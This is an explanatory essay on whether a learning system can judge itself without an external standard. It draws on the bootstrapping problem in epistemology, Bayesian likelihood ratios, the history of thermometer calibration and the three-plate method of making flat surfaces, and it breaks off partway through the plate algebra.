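# Can a Learning System Learn to Judge Itself Reliably Without an External Standard?

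## Why a system cannot simply check itself

Self-evaluation is a system's judgement of how good or correct its own outputs are. A language model does this when it grades an essay it has just written, and an image classifier does it when it trains on its most confident guesses as if they were correct. The usual alternative is to check outputs against an external standard, which is a source of correctness that does not depend on the system, such as labels written by people, a program that checks proofs, or the outcome of an action. External standards are often expensive, and for some tasks nobody has one. Whether a learning system can learn to judge itself reliably without one is a practical question in machine learning, but the problem is older than the field. The first makers of thermometers had no correct thermometer to compare theirs with, and philosophers have long argued about whether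 anyone can use a source of belief to show that the source itself is trustworthy.

### The captain and the watchmaker

Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, tell a story about a tourist in Zanzibar who asks a retired ship's captain how he knows his noon gun is on time. The captain says he sets his watch by the clock in the town watchmaker's window. Later she asks the watchmaker how he keeps his clocks right, and he says he sets them by the noon gun. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) uses the island's name for any set of measured values that agree with one another but have lost their connection to the world. The story is a parable, and its setting varies; a version in the mailing-list thread *clock and cannon at noon story* takes place in Gibraltar.

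Their arrangement does let the two men agree to meet at two o'clock and turn up together. But they cannot infer that it is two o'clock anywhere else, so a captain who wants to catch a BBC programme needs some other source. Suppose the watchmaker hears the gun when his clocks read 12:08. He knows that something is off, but not what. Isaac writes that he could reset the clocks to the gun, split the difference at 12:04, or conclude that the gun does not track noon at all, perhaps because the captain fires it when he is hungry. The watchmaker cannot choose between these options from the two readings alone.

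The loop can also drift while the two men continue to agree. Cook (2014), in the same thread, quotes a calculation by another member, Michael Blazer. Suppose the gun stands a mile from the shop and the watchmaker resets an otherwise steady clock each day to the sound. Sound takes nearly five seconds to travel a mile, so the clock falls that much further behind each day, and so does the gun, because the captain fires it by the clock. After ten years the "noon" gun goes off later than 4:30 in the afternoon. Every day, the two men would have found each other punctual to within five seconds. Cook supposes that the watchmaker knows the distance and the speed of sound and allows for the delay. That would stop the drift, but only by using two facts from outside the loop, and it would not correct any error the clock had on the first day.

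### A fuel gauge that confirms itself

Philosophers discuss a version of this loop with only one instrument in it, under the name of bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000, and Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out in steps. A driver called Roxanne has a fuel gauge that happens to be reliable. She has never looked into the matter, and has no reason to think the gauge reliable or to think it unreliable. Each day she reasons as follows:

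1. The gauge reads "full". (She can see that it does.)
2. The tank is full. (She believes the gauge.)
3. So on this occasion the gauge matched the tank.

The next day the needle may stand at a quarter, and she notes that the gauge matched the tank again. After many days she has a long list of matches and no failures, and she infers by ordinary induction that the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank.

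Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* traces the view's prominence to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. If reliabilism is right, Roxanne is justified in step 1 because her eyesight is reliable, and in step 2 because the gauge is reliable. Step 3 follows from the first two, and by induction she is justified in concluding that the gauge is reliable. Yet almost everyone who considers the case feels that she has found out nothing about the gauge.

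The problem arises even without induction. In Titelbaum's variant, Roxanne knows beforehand that the gauge either always matches the tank or never does. One reading is then enough for her to "deduce" that it always does.

Titelbaum himself thinks the problem is that Roxanne is conducting a no-lose investigation. In such an investigation, the investigator is not yet justified in believing some claim, knows in advance that the investigation will not justify her in denying it, and knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. Titelbaum holds that no correct theory of justification should allow this, except in odd cases such as those involving memory loss. He points to a long line of thinkers behind the idea, including Karl Popper, who held that a theory can be tested only if some result could count against it.

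He illustrates the point with a king who has heard, from an unreliable source, that the visiting jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to tell the court about his conquests. If Giacomo is a ladies' man, his tales will be true; if he is not, he must invent convincing ones or be put to death. The king therefore knows in advance that he will hear tales of conquest either way. Even if Giacomo is a ladies' man and every tale is true, hearing them gives the king no better grounds for believing the rumour, because his order guaranteed that he would hear such tales.

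Vogel had doubted this kind of diagnosis. He observed that the process by which a person knows she is conscious is perfectly reliable, even though it can never return the answer "no". Titelbaum replies that nobody starts that inquiry without justification, because anyone able to ask whether she is conscious is already justified in believing that she is. The exception looks real but narrow, because the makers of a new instrument or model do start out not knowing whether it works.

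### The same point in probabilities

Bayesian reasoning, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, gives the diagnosis a number. Write R for "the gauge is reliable" and E for "the check reports a match". Bayes' theorem then says:

odds on R after the check = odds on R before × P(E if R is true) / P(E if R is false)

The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, compares the probability of the result if the gauge is reliable with its probability if the gauge is unreliable. Roxanne's procedure always produces a match in either case, because she gets her figure for the tank's contents from the gauge itself. Both probabilities are therefore 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a thousand checks.

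Roxanne could instead check the gauge against a dipstick. If a reliable gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time and a broken one agrees by luck 20% of the time (these figures are invented), one match multiplies the odds on R by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. That raises even odds to a probability of about 83%, and three independent matches raise them to about 99%. A single mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.80, which lowers even odds to a probability of about 6%. A match can raise Roxanne's confidence because a mismatch could have lowered it. For any test, her probability for R beforehand must equal the average of her possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is, so her probability cannot change if only one result is possible.

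Most real checks fall between the dipstick and the bare list. Suppose that whatever breaks the gauge also has an 80% chance of corrupting the dipstick in the same way, for instance because the same factory printed a wrong scale on both. When the gauge is broken, the two now agree 84% of the time: 80% through the common fault, plus a fifth of the remaining 20% by chance. The likelihood ratio drops from 4.75 to about 1.13. Agreement is still evidence that the gauge works, but much weaker evidence than someone who believed the dipstick was independent would think. A shared error is a mistake that two or more judges or instruments make together, so that comparing them does not reveal it. It weakens a check by pulling this ratio towards 1.

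A self-check is informative only if it is more likely to fail when the system is wrong than when it is right. Being able to fail is not enough, because a check that fails at random, like a coin toss, gives no evidence about whether the system is wrong.

Other philosophers place the fault elsewhere. Jonathan Weisberg recommended rejecting this whole type of reasoning. Douven and Kelp (2013) reply in *Proper bootstrapping* that a blanket ban goes too far and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism. Barnett (2014) finds the error earlier, arguing that a person should not rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. On that view, Roxanne went wrong at step 2, when she took the gauge's reading as settling what was in the tank. If Barnett is right and a model's reliability is unknown, its grades of its own answers are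 no more suspect than the answers themselves, and users should trust neither until they have some other evidence.

### Whether a source can vouch for itself

The fuel gauge example illustrates what Stewart Cohen, in 2002, named the problem of easy knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he argued that the problem affects any theory that lets a person gain knowledge from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. The person could then collect some knowledge from the source, notice that all of it is true, and conclude that the source is reliable. To prevent this, a theory must say that nobody can learn anything from a source before establishing its reliability. But a person can establish a source's reliability only by comparing some of its outputs with the truth, which requires another source that falls under the same rule, and she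 soon runs out of sources. Ancient sceptics knew this regress as the problem of the criterion, and James Van Cleve has argued that the only choice is between accepting easy knowledge and having no knowledge at all.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, showed how hard it is to check a basic source of belief, such as sense perception, without relying on that same source. If a friend believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, Alston can check by looking for himself, but then he relies on perception to check perception. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to look at the photograph. He then imagines a large sample of perceptual beliefs of which 97% turn out to be true, and asks what is wrong with concluding that perception is reliable. The argument is not circular in the simple logical sense, because the conclusion is not among the premises. But a person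 has to take perception to be reliable, at least in practice, before she can regard herself as entitled to those premises. Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

Alston's verdict amounts to the reliabilist reply to the problem. If perception is in fact reliable, perceptual beliefs can be justified even if no one has shown that it is, and a person can reason from them to a justified belief that perception is reliable. Requiring her to prove each source reliable first starts a regress, and any stopping place is arbitrary. Alston conceded that this circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who truly doubts perception, since that person will doubt the premises too.

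The reply may well be right about knowledge, but it doesn't help someone choose between instruments. Alston himself later made this point with a crystal ball, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, then we can use its record, as read off by crystal-ball gazing, to show that it is reliable. The same conditional holds for every method, so it doesn't separate the ones to trust from the ones to avoid. An engineer with a new grader likewise doesn't know whether her model is like a Roxanne with a sound gauge or one with a faulty gauge, because the list of matches is the same length in both cases.

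Philosophers still disagree about whether a method can certify itself. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) restates the difficulty. Something seems deeply wrong with self-certification, yet it is hard to say why a legitimate method may not do it. Instrument makers went ahead without an answer, using what the philosopher Hasok Chang calls epistemic iteration. They started from an imperfect standard and used its results to correct and replace it.

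### Noise and offset

A system can detect some of its own faults. Roxanne's list is worthless partly because, in Titelbaum's version of the story, her brother may drive the car or partly fill the tank before she checks, so no pattern in the readings can reveal that the gauge is faulty. Without the brother, a needle that stayed at "full" after 300 miles of driving would be suspicious, and one that jumped between empty and full while the car was parked would be more so. Goldman made a similar point about eyesight, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. People whose vision went wrong at random would notice, because they would form many inconsistent beliefs, but people whose vision went wrong systematically might form a consistent, false picture and go on trusting their eyesight.

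Measurement theory distinguishes random error from systematic error. Random error varies independently from case to case and shrinks when many cases are averaged, while systematic error pushes many cases the same way and survives averaging. Suppose a bag of flour weighs exactly 1,000 grams, and a kitchen scale adds 5 grams to every reading, plus random error with a standard deviation of 10 grams. A single weighing might show 993 or 1,018. The scatter in an average falls with the square root of the number of readings, so the average of 100 weighings has a standard deviation of only 1 gram (10 divided by 10) and will be close to 1,005. The average of 10,000 weighings will be within a fraction of a gram of 1,005. The first hundred readings cut the typical error from about 11 grams to about 5, but further readings barely reduce it and mainly increase confidence in the wrong number.

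The owner of the scale can work out the scatter without a reference weight by weighing the same bag repeatedly, but this won't reveal the 5-gram error. According to Isaac, ordinary statistics are enough to measure precision, the degree to which repeated measurements agree. Estimating systematic error takes theory and some imagination, because the experimenter has to guess what might be biasing the measurements, and she may never think of the right cause.

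The boundary can move, though. Isaac describes an experiment by Westphal and colleagues on the gravitational pull between two tiny gold spheres. Larger masses moving nearby also pulled on the spheres, in ways too complicated to calculate. The experimenters moved one sphere back and forth in a regular rhythm. The attraction between the spheres followed that rhythm but the outside pulls did not, so the experimenters could treat the outside pulls as background noise. They could do this without a list of the outside masses, but they had to know that such pulls existed and find a change that would affect the attraction between the spheres without affecting those pulls.

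### Agreement, calibration and correctness

Agreement, correctness and calibration are easy to confuse, but only agreement can be measured without knowing the right answers. Agreement means that two judges, or one judge asked twice, give the same verdict. Correctness means that the verdict is right. Calibration applies to a judge that reports how sure it is, and means that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A calibrated judge can still be uninformative. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes rainy days from dry ones.

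Anyone can count how often two models agree, but measuring how often they are right or how many mistakes they share requires ground truth, meaning the correct answers. Models can agree equally often at very different levels of accuracy. Suppose two models agree on about 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, this could happen when each is right 95% of the time or when each is right only 5% of the time. If they share most of their mistakes, each could be right on only half the questions. Isaac describes a real case of misleading agreement, in which measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's.

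### How a language model learns from a grade

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in a vast amount of text. Later stages, known as fine-tuning, steer it towards useful answers. One way is to give it examples to imitate. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt (the text a user or developer gives it), each answer receives a score called the reward, and the parameters are adjusted to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward can come from a verifier (a program, model or person that accepts or rejects outputs), from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from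 the model grading itself. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as "cat" and "dog", usually learns more simply, from examples labelled with the right category.

The fuel-gauge problem is more serious when a model trains on its own grades or labels, because the training changes the model, whereas Roxanne's list doesn't change her gauge. If the model gives high marks to a certain kind of wrong answer, reinforcement learning makes that kind of answer more common, and the next round of grading starts with the changed model.

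### What counts as an external standard

A standard can be external to one fault but not to another. The dipstick is independent of the float and wiring in Roxanne's gauge, but she reads the dipstick and the gauge with the same eyes, so comparing them will not help if her eyesight is the problem. Alston's goldfinch example suggests that nobody has a standard independent of everything. In practice, a check only needs to be free of the particular fault someone is worried about. For instance, a program that checks proofs will catch a faulty deduction however confident the model was, but it will not detect that the model proved a different theorem from the one the user had in mind.

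Outside information also gets into systems that seem to work without it. A classifier that labels a million images for itself has often started from a few thousand that people labelled, and those labels define its categories. Similarly, a researcher may try twenty wordings of the instruction "grade this answer" and keep the one whose grades best match a set of questions with known answers. The model then grades itself without an answer key, but the researcher used one to choose the prompt. Known answers can also inform the decision about when to stop training. Pre-training supplies outside information on a huge scale, because people wrote much of the text and had mostly got their sums right.

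The external standard that is hardest to notice is an assumption. Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each judge has a 40% chance instead, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. In both cases the votes split roughly 60 to 40, so someone who sees only the votes cannot tell which group cast them. To trust the majority, she has to assume that the judges do better than chance, and her reason for assuming this has to come from outside the votes.

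## Thermometers before there was a true temperature scale

The makers of early thermometers had the fuel-gauge problem without a dipstick. A thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid, and its user has to know which height goes with which temperature. Hasok Chang, in a 2004 book on the history of thermometry, called the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, breaks it into four steps:

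1. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. She cannot observe X directly, so she infers it from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X for each value of Y: X = f(Y).
4. To find or test f by experiment she would have to know both X and Y, and she cannot know X until she has f.

The easy way out is to assume that the liquid expands evenly. The maker marks the column's height in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the distance between the marks into a hundred equal parts. But liquids expand in different ways, so thermometers made like this disagree:

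| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The columns match at 0 and 100 only because the makers set them to. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 6 degrees lower and the water thermometer 24 degrees lower. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang explains why nobody could tell which was right. Physicists could plot the volume of mercury against real temperature to check whether it expands evenly only if they already had a thermometer they trusted. A good enough theory of heat could also have settled the question, but they needed a trustworthy thermometer to develop one.

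### De Luc's mixtures

Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, thought he could produce a known temperature without a thermometer by mixing freezing and boiling water in an insulated vessel. Equal weights should settle exactly halfway between the two temperatures, and one part boiling water to three parts freezing water should settle a quarter of the way up the scale. He could then put a thermometer into each mixture and compare its reading with the calculated temperature.

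De Luc's results, published in 1772, use a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, so the halfway point is 40. Mercury read 38.6 there. Its shortfall was largest around the middle of the scale, at 1.4 degrees, and fell to 0.3 or 0.4 near the ends. Every other liquid did worse. At the halfway point, olive oil read 37.8, camomile oil 37.2, thyme oil 37.0, saturated salt water 34.9, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had surely given us mercury for making thermometers.

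A thermometer could fail this comparison, and most did, so De Luc's procedure was better than Roxanne's. Its weakness was that the calculated temperature is right only if the specific heat of water is constant, meaning that a given weight of water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any starting temperature. If hot water took more heat per degree than cold water, each degree the hot half cooled would warm the cold half by more than one degree, and the mixture would settle above the halfway point. To check this assumption, De Luc would have had to add measured amounts of heat to water and read its temperature, which again required a thermometer he could trust.

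The English chemist John Dalton disputed the assumption in *New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808). He treated heat as a fluid called caloric and argued that a body can hold more of it as the body expands. He reported that freezing and boiling water lose about a ninetieth of their volume when mixed, and reasoned that this shrinkage must squeeze out heat and warm the mixture above the true mean. De Luc's mixture read about 119 degrees on a Fahrenheit mercury thermometer, against an arithmetical mean of 122, but Dalton thought the true mean might be as low as 110. Followers of a rival caloric theory, such as the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy, wanted a correction in the opposite direction, so the two sides disagreed even about whether De Luc's mixtures were hotter or colder than he had calculated.

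Modern measurements show that the specific heat of water varies by only about 1% between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's assumption was nearly right. But he had no way to show it, and his argument could not persuade anyone who doubted it. By 1848 experimenters had established that specific heats vary. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, concluded in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* that nobody could build a thermometer on the principle that equal additions of heat make equal degrees.

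### Regnault's comparability test

The French government had commissioned Henri Victor Regnault to collect data for the theory of the steam engine. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is to show true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another under the same conditions. Regnault could apply this test, called comparability, without knowing any true temperature. He took one type of thermometer, varied a feature that should not affect the readings, and checked whether the readings differed.

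For mercury thermometers he varied the glass. His results, published in 1847, include these readings in degrees Celsius:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

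Both mercury thermometers read exactly 100 at the boiling point, but their readings diverge above it because they are made of different kinds of glass, which expand by different amounts. The mercury level depends on how much more the mercury expands than its container. The case against mercury doesn't depend on the air thermometer in the first column, because the two mercury thermometers disagree with each other.

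An air thermometer of the kind Regnault tested holds air at a fixed volume and measures its pressure, which rises with temperature. Leaving aside small corrections, the reading is

temperature = 100 × (P − P₀) / (P₁₀₀ − P₀)

where P is the pressure now, and P₀ and P₁₀₀ are the pressures at the freezing and boiling points. Regnault varied the density of the air. One thermometer had a pressure of about 763 millimetres of mercury at 0 degrees and the other about 583. They differed by 0.17 degrees at about 156, by 0.02 at 212, by 0.22 at 281 and by 0.29 at 340. The container causes much less trouble here, because air expands more than a hundred times as much as glass, while mercury expands only about seven times as much.

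Regnault then compared air with other gases. A thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide, then called sulphurous acid gas, read lower than the air thermometer, and the gap grew steadily from 0.46 degrees at about 137 degrees to 2.95 degrees at about 321 degrees. According to *High Temperatures*, an old textbook on measuring heat, hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers stayed within about 0.2 degrees of the air thermometer, a difference Regnault took to be the limit of his accuracy. He adopted the air thermometer as his standard and used no other above 100 degrees.

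Mercury could fail this test, and it did. But the test relies on one assumption, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. Without it, Regnault could have accepted both 360.5 and 354.0 as the temperature of the same bath. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify the principle. If two thermometers in one bath give different readings, experimenters blame the thermometers and never consider that the bath might have two temperatures. He allows that the principle could still be false. But it is a much weaker assumption than De Luc's, because it involves no claim about how heat behaves.

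Regnault also seems to have cheated a little. Some of the air in his apparatus sat in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, the type he was about to discredit. Chang defends him on the grounds that the tubes held little air, that they stayed at moderate temperatures where mercury thermometers work well, and that Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, however he had arrived at them.

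The last of these grounds is weaker than it looks. If two air thermometers had the same proportion of their air in the tubes, a wrong mercury reading would shift both results by the same amount, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Regnault was protected because the effect was small. *High Temperatures* reports that mercury thermometers disagreed by no more than 0.3 degrees between 0 and 100 degrees. If the tubes held 1% of the volume (an invented figure), a mercury error of that size would change a reading of 340 degrees by only about a hundredth of a degree.

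Comparability can rule out a type of thermometer but cannot show that a type is correct. Two types might each pass and still disagree with each other, or every type might fail. Regnault could also have kept testing variations indefinitely. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, observes that Regnault had to judge at some point that the agreement was good enough to work with.

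Pierre Chappuis, working later at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures with much finer instruments, found that gas thermometers differ systematically even between 0 and 100 degrees. Nitrogen read about 0.01 degrees above hydrogen over most of that range, and about 0.05 above carbon dioxide. Regnault could not have detected gaps that small. Once they were known, agreement between thermometers could no longer settle which gas to use, so the Bureau had to choose, and it picked hydrogen at a constant volume and a specified starting pressure.

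### From skin to an absolute scale

Thermometry began with a much worse instrument than the mercury-in-glass thermometer. Chang uses epistemic iteration, the repeated correction of an imperfect standard using results obtained with it, to explain how people got from that instrument to a scale they could use to correct Regnault's.

The first standard for temperature was touch. People noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when things felt warmer and fell when they felt colder, which gave them a thermoscope, a thermometer without numbers. Their only reason to think it showed warmth was that it mostly agreed with their sensations, yet they soon trusted it even when the two disagreed. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm bucket, the first hand feels cool and the second feels warm. The thermoscope gives a single reading for the bucket,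 and experimenters trusted that reading over their hands. They were already using the principle of single value, long before Regnault.

Chang's principle of respect requires the new standard to agree with the old one well enough to count as measuring the same thing, but it doesn't have to agree everywhere. If a thermoscope's reading had risen in snow and fallen beside a fire, people would never have trusted it over their sense of touch.

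A thermoscope can rank things by warmth but cannot measure how much warmer one is than another. To assign numbers, makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's slides on the early history list candidates including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a person could bear to hold a hand in. A thermoscope could help rule out bad candidates, because at a true fixed point its liquid should return to the same mark each time.

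Even the boiling point of water was less steady than people had assumed. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2 degrees before it boiled. The English physicist Henry Cavendish recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead. This worked well because the steam stayed within a few tenths of 100 degrees even when the water beneath it was above 105. In the 1880s John Aitken found that steam normally condenses on dust, and that in dust-free air he could cool it below its normal condensing temperature without it condensing. The steam point had been steady because ordinary air contains dust, a condition nobody had planned or checked.

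Numerical thermometers then made Regnault's comparisons possible, and those comparisons exposed the faults of mercury. But the air thermometer still depended on one substance, and Thomson described its scale as "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", though good enough for practice. His 1848 proposal used Sadi Carnot's theory that the work a perfect heat engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs, not on whether it uses steam or air. Thomson therefore defined a degree as the drop in temperature that yields a fixed amount of work per unit of heat. On this scale, 200 degrees of the air thermometer became about 180.

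James Joule then convinced Thomson that an engine turns some of its heat into work, which Carnot's theory had ruled out. In 1854 Thomson replaced his definition with the one that physicists kept. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Nobody can build a perfect engine, but the theory implied that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show these temperatures exactly, so Thomson needed only to find out how far real gases fall short of the ideal. He and Joule forced gases through a narrow opening, which cools most real gases slightly but would not cool an ideal one, and calculated the corrections from the cooling. According to NYU's table of their results, an air thermometer reads about 0.04 degrees too high at 40 on the absolute scale (counted from the melting point of ice) and about 0.41 too low at 300.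 All air thermometers share roughly this error, so comparing them with each other could not have revealed it. The error was small in practice, and *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a nineteenth-century paper, credits Joule and Thomson with showing that Regnault's instruments agreed in practice with the absolute scale.

The correction looks circular, because Joule and Thomson used ordinary thermometers to measure the cooling. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later showed how to manage the circle by going round it repeatedly. They wrote the law for a real gas as

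pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. The number φ measures how far the gas departs from the ideal, but it depends on T, the temperature that the experimenter wants to find. She starts by using the uncorrected air-thermometer reading for T, works out φ, corrects the reading, and then repeats the calculation with the corrected figure.

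This works because φ is small, about 0.0012 near freezing at ordinary pressure. Since φ depends on the cube of T, each round reduces a small error in T to about 3φ, or about 0.0035, of its size, making it almost 300 times smaller. The loop converges even if the measured coefficient 0.001173 is wrong, but more rounds can't remove that error because the experimenter uses the same coefficient every time. Joule and Thomson's figure for the absolute temperature of melting ice was 273.7 degrees, about half a degree above today's value of 273.15.

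Most steps in epistemic iteration have no formula like this one. On The HPS Podcast, Chang admits that he cannot say exactly how people get from one stage to the next, for instance from a thermoscope to a numbered thermometer. He also accepts that a line of inquiry can reach a dead end, and that people then have to start again from a different provisional standard.

### Why agreement should count

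Philosophers disagree about what justified the people who did all this. Foundationalists think that knowledge rests on some beliefs that need no support from others. Coherentists deny that such beliefs exist and think that a belief is justified by fitting into a system whose parts support one another. Chang is a coherentist, though he offers coherentism mainly as an account of how knowledge improves. He compares the process to using scratched glasses to see the scratches on them. NYU's slides also report his view that closeness to the truth cannot measure scientific progress, because nobody can check it. People can, however, check whether a new standard is more precise, more consistent or wider in scope than the last.

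The freezing point of mercury, which a mercury thermometer can't measure, provides good evidence for his view. Granados Mateo describes how the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured it with an air thermometer, a thermocouple (which uses the voltage between two metals) and alcohol thermometers. None of them had a proven scale at such temperatures, but they all gave about −40 degrees, close to the modern value of −38.8.

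Dalton's work is a good case against relying on coherence alone. He proposed a temperature scale on which four regularities took a simple form: the expansion of liquids, the pressure of steam, the expansion of gases and the rate at which hot bodies cool. He thought that so many regularities were almost enough to establish the scale. But it put the midpoint between freezing and boiling at 110 degrees on an ordinary Fahrenheit thermometer, or about 43 Celsius. On Thomson's scale, which physicists later adopted, the midpoint falls within a few hundredths of a degree of 50 on the air thermometer, so Dalton's midpoint was nearly 7 degrees too low.

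*on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a review of Chang's book on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason for valuing agreement that works better in such cases. Fire makes things feel hot, melts ice and drives up columns of mercury and alcohol. The best explanation is that one property underlies all these effects, and "temperature" is the name for that property, whatever it is. On this reading, agreement is evidence that the instruments are responding to a common cause, but does not justify a measurement by itself. The reviewer leaves open whether Chang would disagree. Alistair Isaac does disagree with Chang, and argues in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2019) that precise, converging results reveal stable features of the world.

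The common-cause reading also helps us judge how strong the evidence from a particular agreement is. Regnault's two air thermometers would have agreed even if air expanded very unevenly, as long as it did so in the same way at both densities. Their agreement therefore showed little more than that density hardly mattered. Pouillet's instruments worked on different principles and had fewer sources of error in common, so their agreement is better evidence about the temperature itself. The review also cautions, crediting the point to the language model Claude Opus 4.5, that instruments may agree because they track separate properties that happen to rise and fall together over the range tested. The evidence is stronger when the instruments differ more in design and agree over a wider range.

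The reviewer, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, doubts that a model's capability can be measured as temperature was. One model may be better at writing Python and another at translating Latin into English, so their ranking depends on which tasks the evaluator cares about. It is also unclear whether to measure the neural network alone or together with the software that helps it do useful work. And a capability score is little guide to what a model can do unless someone has also measured how difficult the tasks are, a problem with no close parallel in thermometry. Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because he assumed that a bath has only one temperature. Evaluators cannot yet assume that a model has only one level of capability, so two tests that rank the same models differently may both be sound.

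## Flat surfaces made by comparing three plates

Regnault could reject a type of thermometer by comparison, but he could not prove that any type was correct. Engineers of the same period, however, could make iron plates flat by comparing them only with one another. With the right set of comparisons, a flat plane is the only possible result.

Machinists use a surface plate, a thick slab with one very flat face, to check the flatness of other parts. The first good ones were hard to make because machines copy their own faults into the work. A planing machine cuts metal along slides, so any bend in the slides reappears in the metal. The English toolmaker Joseph Whitworth made this point in an 1840 paper, quoted on the *Joseph Whitworth* page of Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry. Machinists needed a way to make a surface flatter than any they already had.

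### Colour, scraper and a third plate

Henry Maudslay's engineering works in London had a method for making flat plates by about 1830. James Nasmyth, who worked there, recalls in his autobiography, *James Nasmyth, Engineer*, that Maudslay kept standard plates on the benches so that his men could test their work. The men made these plates three at a time, rubbing each against the others to wear down the high places, then removing the last projecting points with hard steel scrapers. One finished plate laid on another would float on a thin film of air. Once the two had settled together, a man could separate them only by sliding them apart.

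Whitworth, who joined Maudslay's in 1825, left a fuller account of the marking, which Grace's Guide reprints. He took two surfaces as accurate as a planing machine could make them, coated one thinly with colour and rubbed the other over it. The colour appeared in spots and patches, rather than spreading evenly as it would have on two true surfaces. The spots marked the high places, so he scraped those down and tried again. But he saw that two plates could fit perfectly without being flat, because one might be hollow and the other domed. He added a third plate and worked on all three until every pair fitted, and he wrote that he knew only then that he had true planes.

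His obituaries differ on how much credit he deserves. One from 1888 calls the method his first great discovery, but *Engineering* said a year earlier that others had suggested it before him. Nasmyth thought the method was a very old trick.

Holtzapffel, in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, explains how to choose which plates to scrape. The machinist finds the two plates that seem to have the same error, scrapes both equally until they fit each other, and then tries the third against them. Suppose plate A is domed by 20 micrometres (the figures are invented). Plates B and C, which he has fitted to A, are each hollow by 20, so when he puts them face to face they touch at the rims and leave a gap of 40 in the middle. If he takes 20 off each rim, both become flat. If he takes 30 off B and 10 off C, they will fit, but B is now domed by 10 and C is hollow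 by 10. This uneven scraping still halves the error, and he can repeat the process.

The plates also have to keep their shape between comparisons. Holtzapffel recommends deep ribs on the back to stop them bending. He prefers resting each plate on three points, as Whitworth proposed, because the plate then bears on the same places however uneven the bench is.

### The algebra of fitting

Write a(x, y) for the height of plate A's surface above a perfect plane, at a point x to the right of the centre and y above it, and define b and c in the same way for the other two plates. To lay B face down on A, the machinist turns it over as if closing a book, which swaps its left and right. The point of B that lands on (x, y) therefore started at (−x, y). Let b′ stand for this mirror image, so that b′(x, y) = b(−x, y). The plates touch everywhere if each high spot on one meets an equally low spot on the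 other, which means that a + b′ = 0. (Overall height and tilt don't matter, because the loose plate takes them up.) The three fits then give:

1. A with B: a + b′ = 0, so b = −a′.
2. B with C: b + c′ = 0, so c′ = a′ and therefore c = a.
3. C with A: c + a′ = 0, so a + a′ = 0.

After the first two fits, A and C have the same shape and B is their counterpart, so A and C could still be domes and B a hollow. The third fit, between A and C, rules this out because it requires a + a′ to be zero. A dome such as −x² − y² is its own mirror image, so a + a′ is twice the dome. The same goes for a hollow.

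However, a + a′ = 0 holds for any shape whose mirror image is its own negative, not only for a = 0. One such shape is the saddle a = xy, because (−x)y = −xy. Since b = −a′ and c = a, all three plates are then the same saddle, with two opposite corners high and the other two low.

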